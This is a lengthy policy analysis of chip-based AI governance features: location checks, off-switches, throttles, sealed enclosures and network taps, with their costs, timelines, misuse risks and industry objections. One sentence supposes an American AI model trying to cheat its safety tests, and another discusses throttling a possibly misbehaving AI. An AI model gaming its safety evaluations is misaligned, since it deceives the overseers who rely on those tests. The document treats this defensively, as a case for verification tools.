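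Older chips are one source of secret compute. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chips with built-in governance features would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace them in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work on the features. A state could also report governed chips as lost and move them to a hidden site. Aarne and Petrie note that this excuse is believable only if chips regularly go missing anyway, as they do now. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 have several times the computing power of 100,000 H100s, roughly the scale that O'Gara and colleagues gave in 2025 as an example for training a frontier model. The smuggled chips are presumably spread across many owners rather than gathered in one secret cluster, but losses on this scale would make a state's false report of missing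 chips easier to believe.

The reply is that monitoring only has to make a secret project risky. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, and intelligence agencies could watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour. Commercial developers would have little use for a secret model, because releasing it would reveal the undeclared training run. A military could use its model without releasing it, so monitoring matters most there.

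### What happens after detection?

In the second game, detected cheating yields only 1 because the rival responds. If the rival responds to a detected violation with probability r, the expected payoff from cheating is 4 − 3dr, and d × r must exceed one third to deter it. A system that catches 60% of violations would deter cheating only if the chance of a response were above 56%. Even perfect detection would fail if the cheater expected a response less than a third of the time.

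A government might well hesitate to respond to an apparent violation, because a chip that stops reporting could just be broken, and a strong response could destroy an agreement the government still wants. The 2024 memo adds that punishment may be pointless if the violation has already led to catastrophe. With reporting features, the obvious response is to stop complying too, but that threat is credible only if the victim can catch up quickly. Rules enforced by the chips make a response less urgent, because the chips would still block forbidden work after their owner had left the agreement.

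A state may also need leverage to get a rival to agree. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the US must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

### Demand for such tools in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted in Fortune (2026), and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses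 that they are asking to prepare for future coordination, not to slow down now. The letter is good evidence that insiders want some means of verification, but not that they want it in hardware, because "technical and governance tools" could mean chips, inspectors or both.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that every frontier company give outside human evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. He called this the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable. He also wanted frontier companies in democracies to agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined US legislation that would include embedded evaluators, testing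 and auditing, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Embedded evaluators could do a lot within one country, but it is much harder to imagine China admitting American evaluators to a military laboratory, or the US admitting Chinese ones. Proofs from chips would be most useful in such laboratories. Amodei also wants the US to maintain export controls while it seeks coordination with China. If Salib is right, the controls make a deal harder to reach, since China could see the deal as an offer to stay behind permanently.

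In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on what they call "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

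Governed chips are poorly suited to checking that pledge. A chip in a drone might prove that its software requires human approval, but Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to stop the owner from swapping the chip in wartime. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of AI in weapons and other mobile devices. The most recent work, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, is more exploratory than any of these plans. It treats oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure as complementary ways to verify commitments, and concludes that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take further research and testing.

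The incident channel looks like a more promising start. If an American model tried to cheat its safety tests, Washington might want to warn Beijing, but Beijing might suspect a trick to slow China down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signed record from the chips could make such a warning believable. The channel would not require either country to limit its AI development, but the two would have to agree beforehand on chips whose signatures both accept.

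## Should the features be developed before they are needed?

New chips take years to develop, so a government that waits until it needs a governance feature will probably get it too late. If a warning came through an incident channel between the United States and China, for example, they could not design a chip they both trusted that same week. Supporters therefore want engineers to start now, even though nobody knows whether the features will be needed.

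O'Gara and colleagues argue for developing the features early because of their option value, the benefit of being able to do something later, whether or not one does it. They concede that researchers cannot foresee every use of these features or know whether those uses will be desirable. But they say the research "cannot be purely reactive" because of the lead times. They want it to produce a set of tools that governments and developers can later choose whether to use.

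Having the features ready matters most if a danger could appear suddenly. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a leading lab discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can develop bioweapons. Governments might then want to stop that kind of training within weeks, using whatever tools they already had.

Delay would also cause problems if an agreement came before the features were ready. In the post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, points out that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let the data centres run again for permitted work. On this view, having the tools nearly ready makes a treaty less disruptive and so more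 likely.

### How long does a new chip take?

A change to the silicon usually takes more than two years from design to volume shipment. Changing the circuit board around the chip is faster, and engineers might add a small separate controller within months. A simple firmware change takes one or two months. Nvidia had begun shipping its Rubin generation by October 2026, and the next generation, Feynman, is due in 2028. A silicon feature that engineers began designing in December 2026 would probably miss the first Feynman chips.

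Strong security features could take longer, because nobody has finished working out how to build them. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development. As Ansari notes, CNAS expected the chips to take another four years to spread widely, which makes a total of five and a half to eight years.

### How fast would governed chips take over?

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock of compute eventually grows at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, equivalent to doubling in just under nine months.

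If every new chip carried the feature from launch, and nobody retired any old chips, the ungoverned share of compute after t months would be:

U = 2^(−t/9)

| Months after launch | Ungoverned share if all new compute has the feature | Ungoverned share if 80% of new compute has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 50% | 60% |
| 18 | 25% | 40% |
| 27 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 36 | 6% | 25% |

The last column assumes that some new chips never get the feature, for example because China makes them. The ungoverned share then cannot fall below 20%, however long governments wait.

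Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, provides a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper made up 3% of the company's total computing power in the first quarter of 2023, 49% a year later and 77% after 21 months. Older chips therefore made up 51% at one year and 23% at 21 months, while the formula predicts 40% and 20%. The formula is less accurate at one year because a new generation takes time to reach full production.

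The formula is also sensitive to the growth rate. If doubling took 18 months, the ungoverned share would take four and a half years to fall to 12.5%. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. A treaty that limited chip production would also slow the turnover.

The old chips remain usable even as their share of total compute falls. If the world had 100 units of compute at launch, it would have 800 after 27 months, and the 100 ungoverned units could still do everything they could do before. Better algorithms might let them do more. They would matter less for training the largest models, since the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, but a military might not need the largest model.

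Governments could also collect old chips instead of waiting for new ones to outnumber them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed agreement under which the US and China would move existing chips to licensed data centres that each side could inspect. It cites an estimate that they could find 98.5% of the chips, because most are in huge data centres and customer records would help to find the rest. Turnover would then matter much less, but only after the two countries had agreed.

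### When is an early start worth the money?

Starting early makes sense if

C < p × L

where C is the cost of development and L is the loss from being late. The probability p is the chance that an early start would have the feature ready in time when a later start would not.

Suppose starting now costs $1 billion, and waiting carries a 5% chance of a $100 billion loss. The expected loss from waiting is then $5 billion, five times the cost of starting. Even a 2% chance would justify starting now. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes faster development of verification technology, which numbers like these would support.

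But p is smaller than the chance that anyone will ever need the feature. If starting now would deliver widespread coverage in 2031, and starting two years later would deliver it in 2033, the early start helps only if the feature is needed at some point between those dates.

The calculation also leaves out misuse. A government might switch off an ally's chips during a trade dispute, or a hacker might get hold of the signing key. If m is the chance of serious misuse and H is the harm it would do, the condition becomes

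C + m × H < p × L

If m is 10% and H is $50 billion, again for illustration, the left side rises to $6 billion and starting early is no longer worth it. The limit on m is 8%. If the feature had only an even chance of working when needed, the right side would halve to $2.5 billion and the limit would drop to 3%. C is the easiest of these numbers to estimate. Nobody has good figures for the others, so two careful people could easily reach opposite answers.

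### Research, dormant features and activation

The chance of misuse depends heavily on how far the work goes. Research produces designs and prototypes, and a prototype in a laboratory can't shut down a data centre. Research also costs less than putting a feature into every chip. If it cost $100 million and avoided only a fifth of the $5 billion expected loss in the example, it would still return ten times its cost. However, a government with a finished design would have to wait for chips with the feature to be manufactured and to replace those already in use.

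Chipmakers could remove most of the remaining delay by shipping chips with dormant features, which are built into the hardware but do nothing until someone activates them. If all new chips had carried such a feature for 27 months, a software update could activate it on seven eighths of the world's compute, perhaps within weeks. The extra circuitry might be small. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 tiny security blocks, each able to check a licence, that would add less than 1% to the area of an H100.

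But a dormant off-switch is already a target for hackers, and a foreign buyer has to trust that it will stay dormant. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes enforcement by hardware like FlexHEG as optional, and a buyer will want to know who decides whether to use it. Much of the risk of misuse therefore arises when the chips ship, well before any government activates the feature.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that hardware could require the consent of several parties, as FlexHEG would for new rules. This would make it harder for one government to abuse the switch, but any party whose signature was required could block its use in an emergency.

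Activating the features is a separate political decision from developing them, and many people who want the research would oppose activation in normal times. O'Gara and colleagues want research on operating licences, but envisage governments using them only where the risks warrant it or when dealing with less trusted actors. Someone could consistently fund research on off-switches and accept dormant location reporting in shipped chips, but refuse to ship a dormant off-switch.

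### Could an early design be the wrong one?

Rules can change in less time than it takes to develop a chip. In October 2023, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The government revoked the order 15 months later, in January 2025. If a manufacturer had started designing a chip on the day of the order to enforce this requirement, the requirement would have ended before the chip shipped.

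Thresholds also go out of date. Ansari points out that the threshold in the EU's AI Act is fixed, while frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that rate, compute grows 16-fold during two years of chip design. A limit permanently built into the silicon could be far too low by the time anyone used it.

O'Gara and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty makes flexible features more valuable. Rules that can change would keep the hardware useful for longer and lower the risk of building the wrong thing. But they would also raise the risk of misuse, and buyers could not know what the chip would enforce in five years. A chip that could report new kinds of information but had no way to shut itself down would avoid much of this problem, though governments would then have to do the enforcing.

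### Does building a feature make its use more likely?

Once a feature exists, a government no longer has to pay for it or wait for it, so it may use the feature for purposes that would never have justified building it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows how quickly an available tool can become a requirement. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the software was already in use when Nvidia announced that foreign cloud companies would have to run it, though the company gave no start date. Supporters see this as an example of option value, because the tool was ready when Nvidia wanted it. A skeptic could fairly expect an off-switch to become a requirement in the same way.

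Some critics predict that regulating AI chips would lead to a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to readers who saw an "Orwellian dystopia" in Plan A's chip rules by comparing the rules to the long-standing regulation of everyday foods. The comparison works well for registration and record-keeping requirements, but less well for off-switches, because food regulators can't remotely shut down all the producers in another country.

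### Would firmware do the job sooner?

Firmware updates can reach chips that customers already own, so they avoid the wait for new chips to be designed and old ones to be replaced. To count compute, Ansari suggests adapting the H100's existing counters for near-term domestic rules, where cloud providers are likely to cooperate. Ansari would reserve enclosed processors for cases that need stronger assurance.

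However, an owner who doesn't cooperate could refuse the update or tamper with the result, and Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest option against an adversary. IFP likewise warns that there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring unless security is built into the hardware. Cryptographic proofs could verify some claims with software alone, but IFP finds that they require far too much computation for AI. Firmware could therefore provide much of the benefit for export compliance by honest companies, but much less for an agreement between rival states.

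Rivals might instead add equipment to existing data centres. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes network taps, devices that copy the data travelling between machines. The data centre's owner would keep the copies and give the other side only signed digital fingerprints of them. The other side could later pick a random sample for the owner to load into a secure environment for checking. The owner couldn't alter the sample without changing its fingerprint.

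Network taps would also take time to develop. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved problems, including whether splitting an optical signal weakens it enough to need amplifying, and whether manufacturers could make enough taps that can handle the traffic. It recommends starting with a demonstration on data centres that only run finished models. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimated in July 2026 that technology for monitoring Plan A's data centres would take one to two years to get ready. Its author is not a neutral judge, having recently recommended grants to organisations building that technology.

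### Is it already too late for new silicon?

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If they are right, limits on AI development could be needed within months.

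With work starting in December 2026, the approximate dates are:

| Approach | Could be ready | Works on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 2027 | Yes, if owners install it |
| Network taps | Late 2027 to late 2028 | Yes |
| First chips with new silicon | 2029 or later | No |
| New silicon in seven eighths of compute | 2031 or later | No |

If a crisis comes in 2027, as forecast, chips with new governance features would arrive at least a year too late and would not be in widespread use until about four years after it. AI might speed up chip design, but factories would still need time to make the chips and customers to install them. If the forecast is right, money spent on firmware and taps is much more likely to help at the start of the crisis than money spent on new chips.

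The forecast could easily be wrong, though. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had given only even odds of such an AI researcher arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors but doubt that these would change the main conclusions. If the critical period came in 2032, new silicon could be ready in time, but only if engineers started soon.

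New chips could also be useful if the forecast is right and governments respond by slowing down. An agreement in 2027 might begin with inspectors, idle data centres and a few network taps, and it would need better verification for as long as it lasted. Chips that arrived in 2029 could allow more of those data centres to reopen. The case for starting on new chips now therefore depends on AI development being slower than Lifland and colleagues expect, or on an agreement that lasts until the chips arrive.

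## What would the features cost to design and run?

The cost of starting early, C in the condition above, depends mostly on which feature a government wants. For location software on chips already in use, the servers might cost about ten dollars per chip. A sealed enclosure with its own processor would need years of development and has no public price per chip.

### How much is left to invent?

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 covers 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor, six verify and seven enforce. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale adapted from the readiness levels engineers use for new technology:

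- Currently deployable: working prototypes or products exist.
- Near-term: engineering work remains, but no fundamental research.
- Requires R&D: the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
- Speculative: there is a concept but no clear way to build it.

Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Some mechanisms appear twice below because one version is further along than another.

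| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud providers' usage and billing records; software that recognises AI training in cooperative clouds; power monitoring; trade data | On-site inspections | Cloud providers refusing customers; export controls; compute licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term | Recognising disguised training; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; chip registries | Remote attestation with commercial hardware | Limits on cluster size from outside the chip; controls on chipmaking equipment |
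| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip | Attestation of a chip's workload; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; FlexHEG claims; remote attestation that could withstand a state | Off-switches; remote disablement; compute licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Networking limits inside the chip; remote disablement, for political reasons |

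Nothing in the top row requires a change to a chip. The two near-term mechanisms that rely on chip features, software location checks and commercial attestation, can use hardware that already ships. The bottom two rows contain everything that would count a chip's operations or restrict its work from inside, including RAND's fixed set, which depends on networking limits. Ansari found no analysis of what limit would stop frontier training but still allow legitimate supercomputing, so it is unknown how much useful performance would be lost.

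The rating for location checks looks too cautious, at least where owners cooperate. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to assess where they are. The ratings also come from one author's reading of published work, which could miss private progress inside chipmakers. Ansari did not assess chip area, power use or manufacturing costs, so the taxonomy indicates how much work remains but not what the features would cost.

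### What would each feature cost to build?

| Feature | Engineering time | Extra hardware | Slowdown in normal use | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location software | Already in use | None on the chip | No public figure | About $10 or less for servers |
| Firmware licence or meter | One to two months for a simple change | None | No public figure | No public figure |
| Off-switch circuits | 18 months to four years, with hardened security | About 0.5% of an H100's transistors | No public figure | No public figure |
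| Throttling circuits | No public figure | About 26,000 one-bit storage circuits | No public figure | No public figure |
| FlexHEG added to existing designs | Two to four years if integration is easy | A processor and an enclosure | Roughly 0.5–11% if the chip does the encryption | No public figure |

The server figure comes from Ansari, who cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Spread over 100,000 GPUs, that is less than $10 each. For comparison, the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case were worth roughly $31,000 per chip.

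CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", though it expects pings to be cheaper than inspections in the long run. Staff probably account for part of the cost, since CSET wants inspectors to investigate suspicious results and a certified third party to run the servers.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require ten more officials at BIS, at a total cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. That figure covers only the government's share of the cost and leaves out the chipmakers' engineering work. Exporters already need a licence for advanced chips, so the office does not count new licence conditions as a mandate on industry and does not estimate their cost.

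Firmware can do more than report a location. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processor cores, and one group of them has access to everything in the GPU (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). A firmware update could give these cores new rules to check without new silicon, but outside engineers would need the manufacturer to sign the update.

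### What would new circuits ask of a chip's design?

The embedded off-switch described earlier uses 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the blocks would have to grow once designers added defences against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. Even if the blocks tripled, they would use about 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

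Chip area is therefore unlikely to be the main expense. Design time probably matters more, because a chipmaker that hadn't finished a required feature in time might have to delay a whole product generation. There is no public estimate of what such a delay would cost.

A proposal from Princeton University gives a better idea of the design work. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) look for a way to slow an AI system that may be misbehaving without shutting down the chip. They restrict access to memory in four ways, mostly through the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. They leave the arithmetic circuits alone because disabling some of them would slow almost every program, and disabling them more selectively would mean redesigning the processor cores.

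A language model uses memory differently when reading a prompt than when writing an answer, so a designer who wants to slow both phases heavily needs at least two controls. Reading reuses a lot of data from the cache, so cutting the usable cache to one eighth slows reading by 80% but writing by only 3%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slows writing by 80% and reading by 3%. The other controls limit how often the cache can reply and how many banks of a smaller, local memory the chip can use at once.

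The extra circuitry is tiny. Ma and Forzani's formulas give 5,120, 10,680 and 10,400 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) for the three cache controls, and none for the local-memory control. They kept the numbers low by adapting mechanisms that processors already use for other purposes. The slowest control settles within about 80,000 clock cycles, which at the clock speed they give is 57 microseconds, not the 50 milliseconds the paper states.

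They also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics work. The three cache controls slowed these far less than they slowed the AI workload. The local-memory control had one exception, a scientific program that relies on the same memory.

This is good evidence that a throttle can be small and fairly selective, but it comes from a simulated A100, an older Nvidia chip, running models that had already been trained. Nobody has built the circuits or tested them on a large training run. The flip-flop count also leaves out the parts that decide when to slow the chip and check that the order to do so is genuine. Ma and Forzani expect the exact effects to differ on other chips, so engineers would presumably have to tune the controls for each new generation.

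### Why are sealed enclosures harder?

Petrie and Aarne outline a development programme for FlexHEG that would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its parts are:

| Part | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that reveals tampering | 2–10 |
| Assessing existing processors and designing a new one | 12–44 |
| Recording and checking what the chips compute | About 24 |
| Testing those records against rules | 14 or more |

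That adds up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts and installing them in data centres. If integration proved difficult, deployment would have to wait for chipmakers to build the system into new products.

An enclosure protects only what is inside it, so the system also has to encrypt data that leaves it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that on an H100, encryption would use about 0.5% of the chip's computing power for the ordinary link to the rest of the server, 3% for the fast links between GPUs, and 11% for all traffic to the chip's main memory. Dedicated circuits could handle the encryption instead, but they would take up space and power.

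A larger enclosure could keep more of this traffic inside and reduce the need for encryption, but it would be harder to repair. If each chip has a 3% chance of failing in a given year, an enclosure with eight chips has a 22% chance of at least one failure that year, and one with 72 chips has an 89% chance. Technicians can't simply open the enclosure, because it is designed to detect being opened. The operator could install spare chips, but would have to buy them in advance.

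The enclosure also has to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid must carry away by passing through the enclosure or transferring heat at its wall. The few tamper-responsive devices with the highest US security rating are specialised security products from IBM and Private Machines, and engineers would have to adapt such designs to much hotter AI hardware.

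Petrie and Aarne suggest that buyers might tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level political support. On a $31,000 share of a server, these increases would be $310–620, $1,550 and $6,200, respectively. The percentages are rough guesses about what buyers would accept, not estimates of what the hardware would cost.

### What would the features cost to run?

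Besides servers, a location system needs people to keep records of where each chip should be, help owners whose chips can't connect, and investigate failed checks. Data centres that operate offline need some other arrangement. Nvidia's new rule for foreign neoclouds comes with a new compliance chief, who will report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

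False alarms could easily cost more than the servers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes delay-based methods as complex and often unreliable for finding a precise location. A check that tests only whether a chip could be in China needs less precision, but a slow connection can still make an honest owner's chip fail it.

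If an operator checked 100,000 GPUs every day and one check in 1,000 failed by accident, investigators would face 100 false alarms a day. Waiting for several failures in a row before acting would filter out failures caused by brief congestion, but not those at a data centre whose traffic always takes a long detour. There is no public false-alarm rate for Fleet Intelligence.

Operating licences also require someone to guard the signing keys and issue renewals for as long as the chips remain in use. Longer licences mean fewer renewals, but Petrie and Aarne point out that they let owners put off installing new rules. The order of 50,000 chips discussed earlier would need about 200,000 renewals a year with 90-day licences, or 2.6 million with weekly ones. If one renewal in 10,000 failed, about 20 chips a year would lock with 90-day licences and 260 with weekly ones. In a training run where thousands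 of chips work in step, even one locked chip could stall the job until someone replaced it.

### What if a restriction fails by accident?

A false alarm from a reporting feature leads to an email or an inspection, and the chip keeps working. The same error in a restrictive feature could stop computing at a hospital or bank.

Some protections against attackers make accidents more likely. In the embedded off-switch, each of the 10,000 blocks controls an essential piece of the chip, so that an attacker can't unlock the chip by disabling just one. But a fault in any one block could also stop the chip. If each block had a one-in-ten-million chance of wrongly locking in a year, each chip would have about a one-in-1,000 chance, and a data centre with 50,000 chips would lose about 50 a year. An enclosure that burns out fuses when it detects tampering is even riskier for the owner, because the damage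 from a false alarm is permanent.

Errors that affect every chip at once are much more serious. A faulty update or a long outage at the licence issuer could shut down a whole data centre, and spare chips of the same type would not help. Ma and Forzani likewise call full-chip shutdown a single point of failure. Their throttle would keep a wrongly targeted chip running, but slowly enough to amount to an outage for many customers.

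Engineers could reduce the danger by allowing a grace period or guaranteeing a minimum level of performance, but both would also help an owner who was breaking the rules. Petrie and Aarne note that if the software for a guaranteed minimum contained a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

### "Complex, costly, and unproven"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main trade group, opposes a mandate partly because of cost. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objects to "complex, costly, and unproven security features" and describes the proposed "on-chip mechanisms" as untested and potentially infeasible, but gives no cost figure. CNAS, by contrast, argued in 2024 that much of the required functionality was "already widely deployed". Its examples include iPhones that block unauthorised apps, Google's remote checks on its own data-centre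 chips, and a security device that helps prevent cheating in video games.

"Complex" and "unproven" are fair descriptions of some features, such as a FlexHEG enclosure, but poor descriptions of location software, which is already in wide use. Nvidia representatives privately said such tracking was feasible, according to a congressman's account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

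The bill's wording has added to the confusion. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required chips to be "outfitted with" location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. That deadline is far too short for new silicon and realistic only for software or simple firmware, even though "outfitted with" suggests new hardware. A draft House amendment changed the phrase to "secured by", which leaves more room for methods outside the chip. The Congressional Budget Office thinks the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 could allow audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The trade group's complaint about on-chip mechanisms, made earlier that month, fits the original wording much better than the later wording.

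CNAS also proposed far more than the parts that already ship. Its security module would have to work even if the chip's owner attacked it, and CNAS said its proposals would most likely take years to develop and deploy. The two sides disagree much less about the difficulty of that module than their slogans suggest.

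## Would customers gain security or lose it?

The security module that CNAS proposed in January 2024 would enforce export rules, but many of its parts would also protect the companies that buy and rent AI chips. Supporters of governance features call this a co-benefit. In a December 2024 working paper, CNAS noted that AI developers already want stronger physical security and confidential computing to keep thieves from copying their models. Thieves would use many of the same attacks as a chip owner trying to break a rule, so research on either problem helps with the other.

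Opponents argue that customers would lose security, because if an outsider can check or control a chip, hackers can learn to do it too. The evidence favours supporters on features that only identify a chip, but it favours opponents on features that can stop one from working.

### Who already pays for the parts?

Cloud companies rent the same GPU to one customer after another. If a customer could plant altered firmware in it, that firmware might spy on the next customer, so cloud companies want secure boot. According to CNAS, Nvidia's latest data-centre GPUs also block downgrades to older firmware, which may contain known flaws.

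Attestation lets an operator check thousands of chips remotely, as Google does in its own data centres. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence compares signed evidence from each GPU with Nvidia's records of what a genuine one should report. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN were early users, and Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, praised its "end-to-end visibility", according to Blockchain News. This is only modest evidence of demand for security, because the software is free and Nvidia mostly promoted it, when first describing it in December 2025, as a way to save power, find overheating GPUs and reduce downtime.

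The demand for protected keys and confidential computing is easier to see. An AI developer that rents GPUs has to load its model's weights onto somebody else's machine, and wants proof that the machine's owner can't copy them. CNAS adds that confidential computing lets several parties train a model together without showing one another their code or data. The Open Compute Project, whose members include almost every large chip and computing company, maintains Caliptra, an open specification for hardware-level chip security. The industry was therefore already investing in these parts for its own reasons. Nvidia's location software uses the GPUs' confidential computing functions, according to sources cited in Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025).

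Protection against physical tampering is common in defence and banking but rare in AI data centres. According to CNAS, the H100's confidential computing can't stop physical attackers, including insiders at American AI companies. A dishonest technician might therefore steal a model. The co-benefit argument is strongest for tamper protection, because customers need it and current chips don't meet that need.

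CNAS also suggests slowing the connection between the outside world and the chips that hold a model's weights. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte per second. RAND's fixed set would use a similar limit to stop buyers from linking groups of chips. But the two purposes need very different settings, and the one gigabyte per second in BIS's example would do little to protect a model.

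Location checks could help owners trace stolen chips, but only to a limited extent. Fleet Intelligence is software that the owner installs on a server, so a thief can delete it. The owner would then know that the chip had stopped reporting, but not where it went. To trace it, the chip would need firmware that responds to pings and that the thief can't remove, and the thief would have to connect the chip to the internet.

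### Protection for the customer, or from the customer?

A company that rents a chip wants protection from the company that owns it. Confidential computing aims to provide this, and many governance features also have to resist tampering by the chip's owner. A neocloud might pay for sealed enclosures, even though they would restrict it, because they would attract AI developers who worry about theft.

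Governance features don't give customers security when a chip's owner is also its user. A military laboratory that runs its own models wants protection from foreign spies, but a chip that reports on the laboratory or limits its work gives it nothing in return. Rohlf (2024) compares governance features to digital rights management, the locks that publishers use to stop people from copying films or games they have bought. Companies can sell products that restrict their owners, as Apple does, but buyers usually get something in return, such as protection from malicious apps.

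For many chip buyers, the benefit of built-in governance may just be permission to buy. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs, but called the new US rules "another hurdle". Getting approval is a good commercial reason to install the software, but it isn't a security benefit.

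Governance and customer security features that share parts also share flaws. Once a location check relies on a chip's private key, smugglers and governments have a new reason to find a way to extract the key. A dishonest cloud company could then use the same technique to deceive its renters. But a government that relied on the key would also have more reason to get such flaws fixed, and CNAS suggests that US officials explore rewards for people who report them. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

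### The case against backdoors

Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects any built-in control that could remotely disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, published it in August 2025 after a Chinese regulator summoned the company, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

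Good security depends on several layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system. A kill switch undermines this because whoever gains control of it, by theft, bribery or a software flaw, can bypass all the other layers. Manufacturers put the same design into every chip, so one successful attack could work on all of them. Owners could not remove the switch, which Reber calls "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Governments and companies rushed to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, and Reber argues that it makes no sense to add such a weakness deliberately.

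The blog post lists many machines that contain Nvidia GPUs, including medical scanners, air-traffic systems and game consoles. Many of these would not use a data-centre AI chip, so the list exaggerates what a rule on such chips would put at risk. But hospitals and banks also use services that run in data centres, and those services could fail.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law extends the objection to location checks. Manufacturers sell the same chips to American agencies, military users and operators of critical infrastructure, so hackers who broke the location mechanism might find out where those chips are, or even use the mechanism to get in and disable them. If the rules changed with each chip generation, older chips could keep their vulnerabilities, and security teams already struggle with products that no longer receive updates. The group also expects a location requirement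 to lead to stronger controls, because the Senate bill would have officials study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function.

This last worry is reasonable. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer, planned a bill that would both track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

### What went wrong with the Clipper chip?

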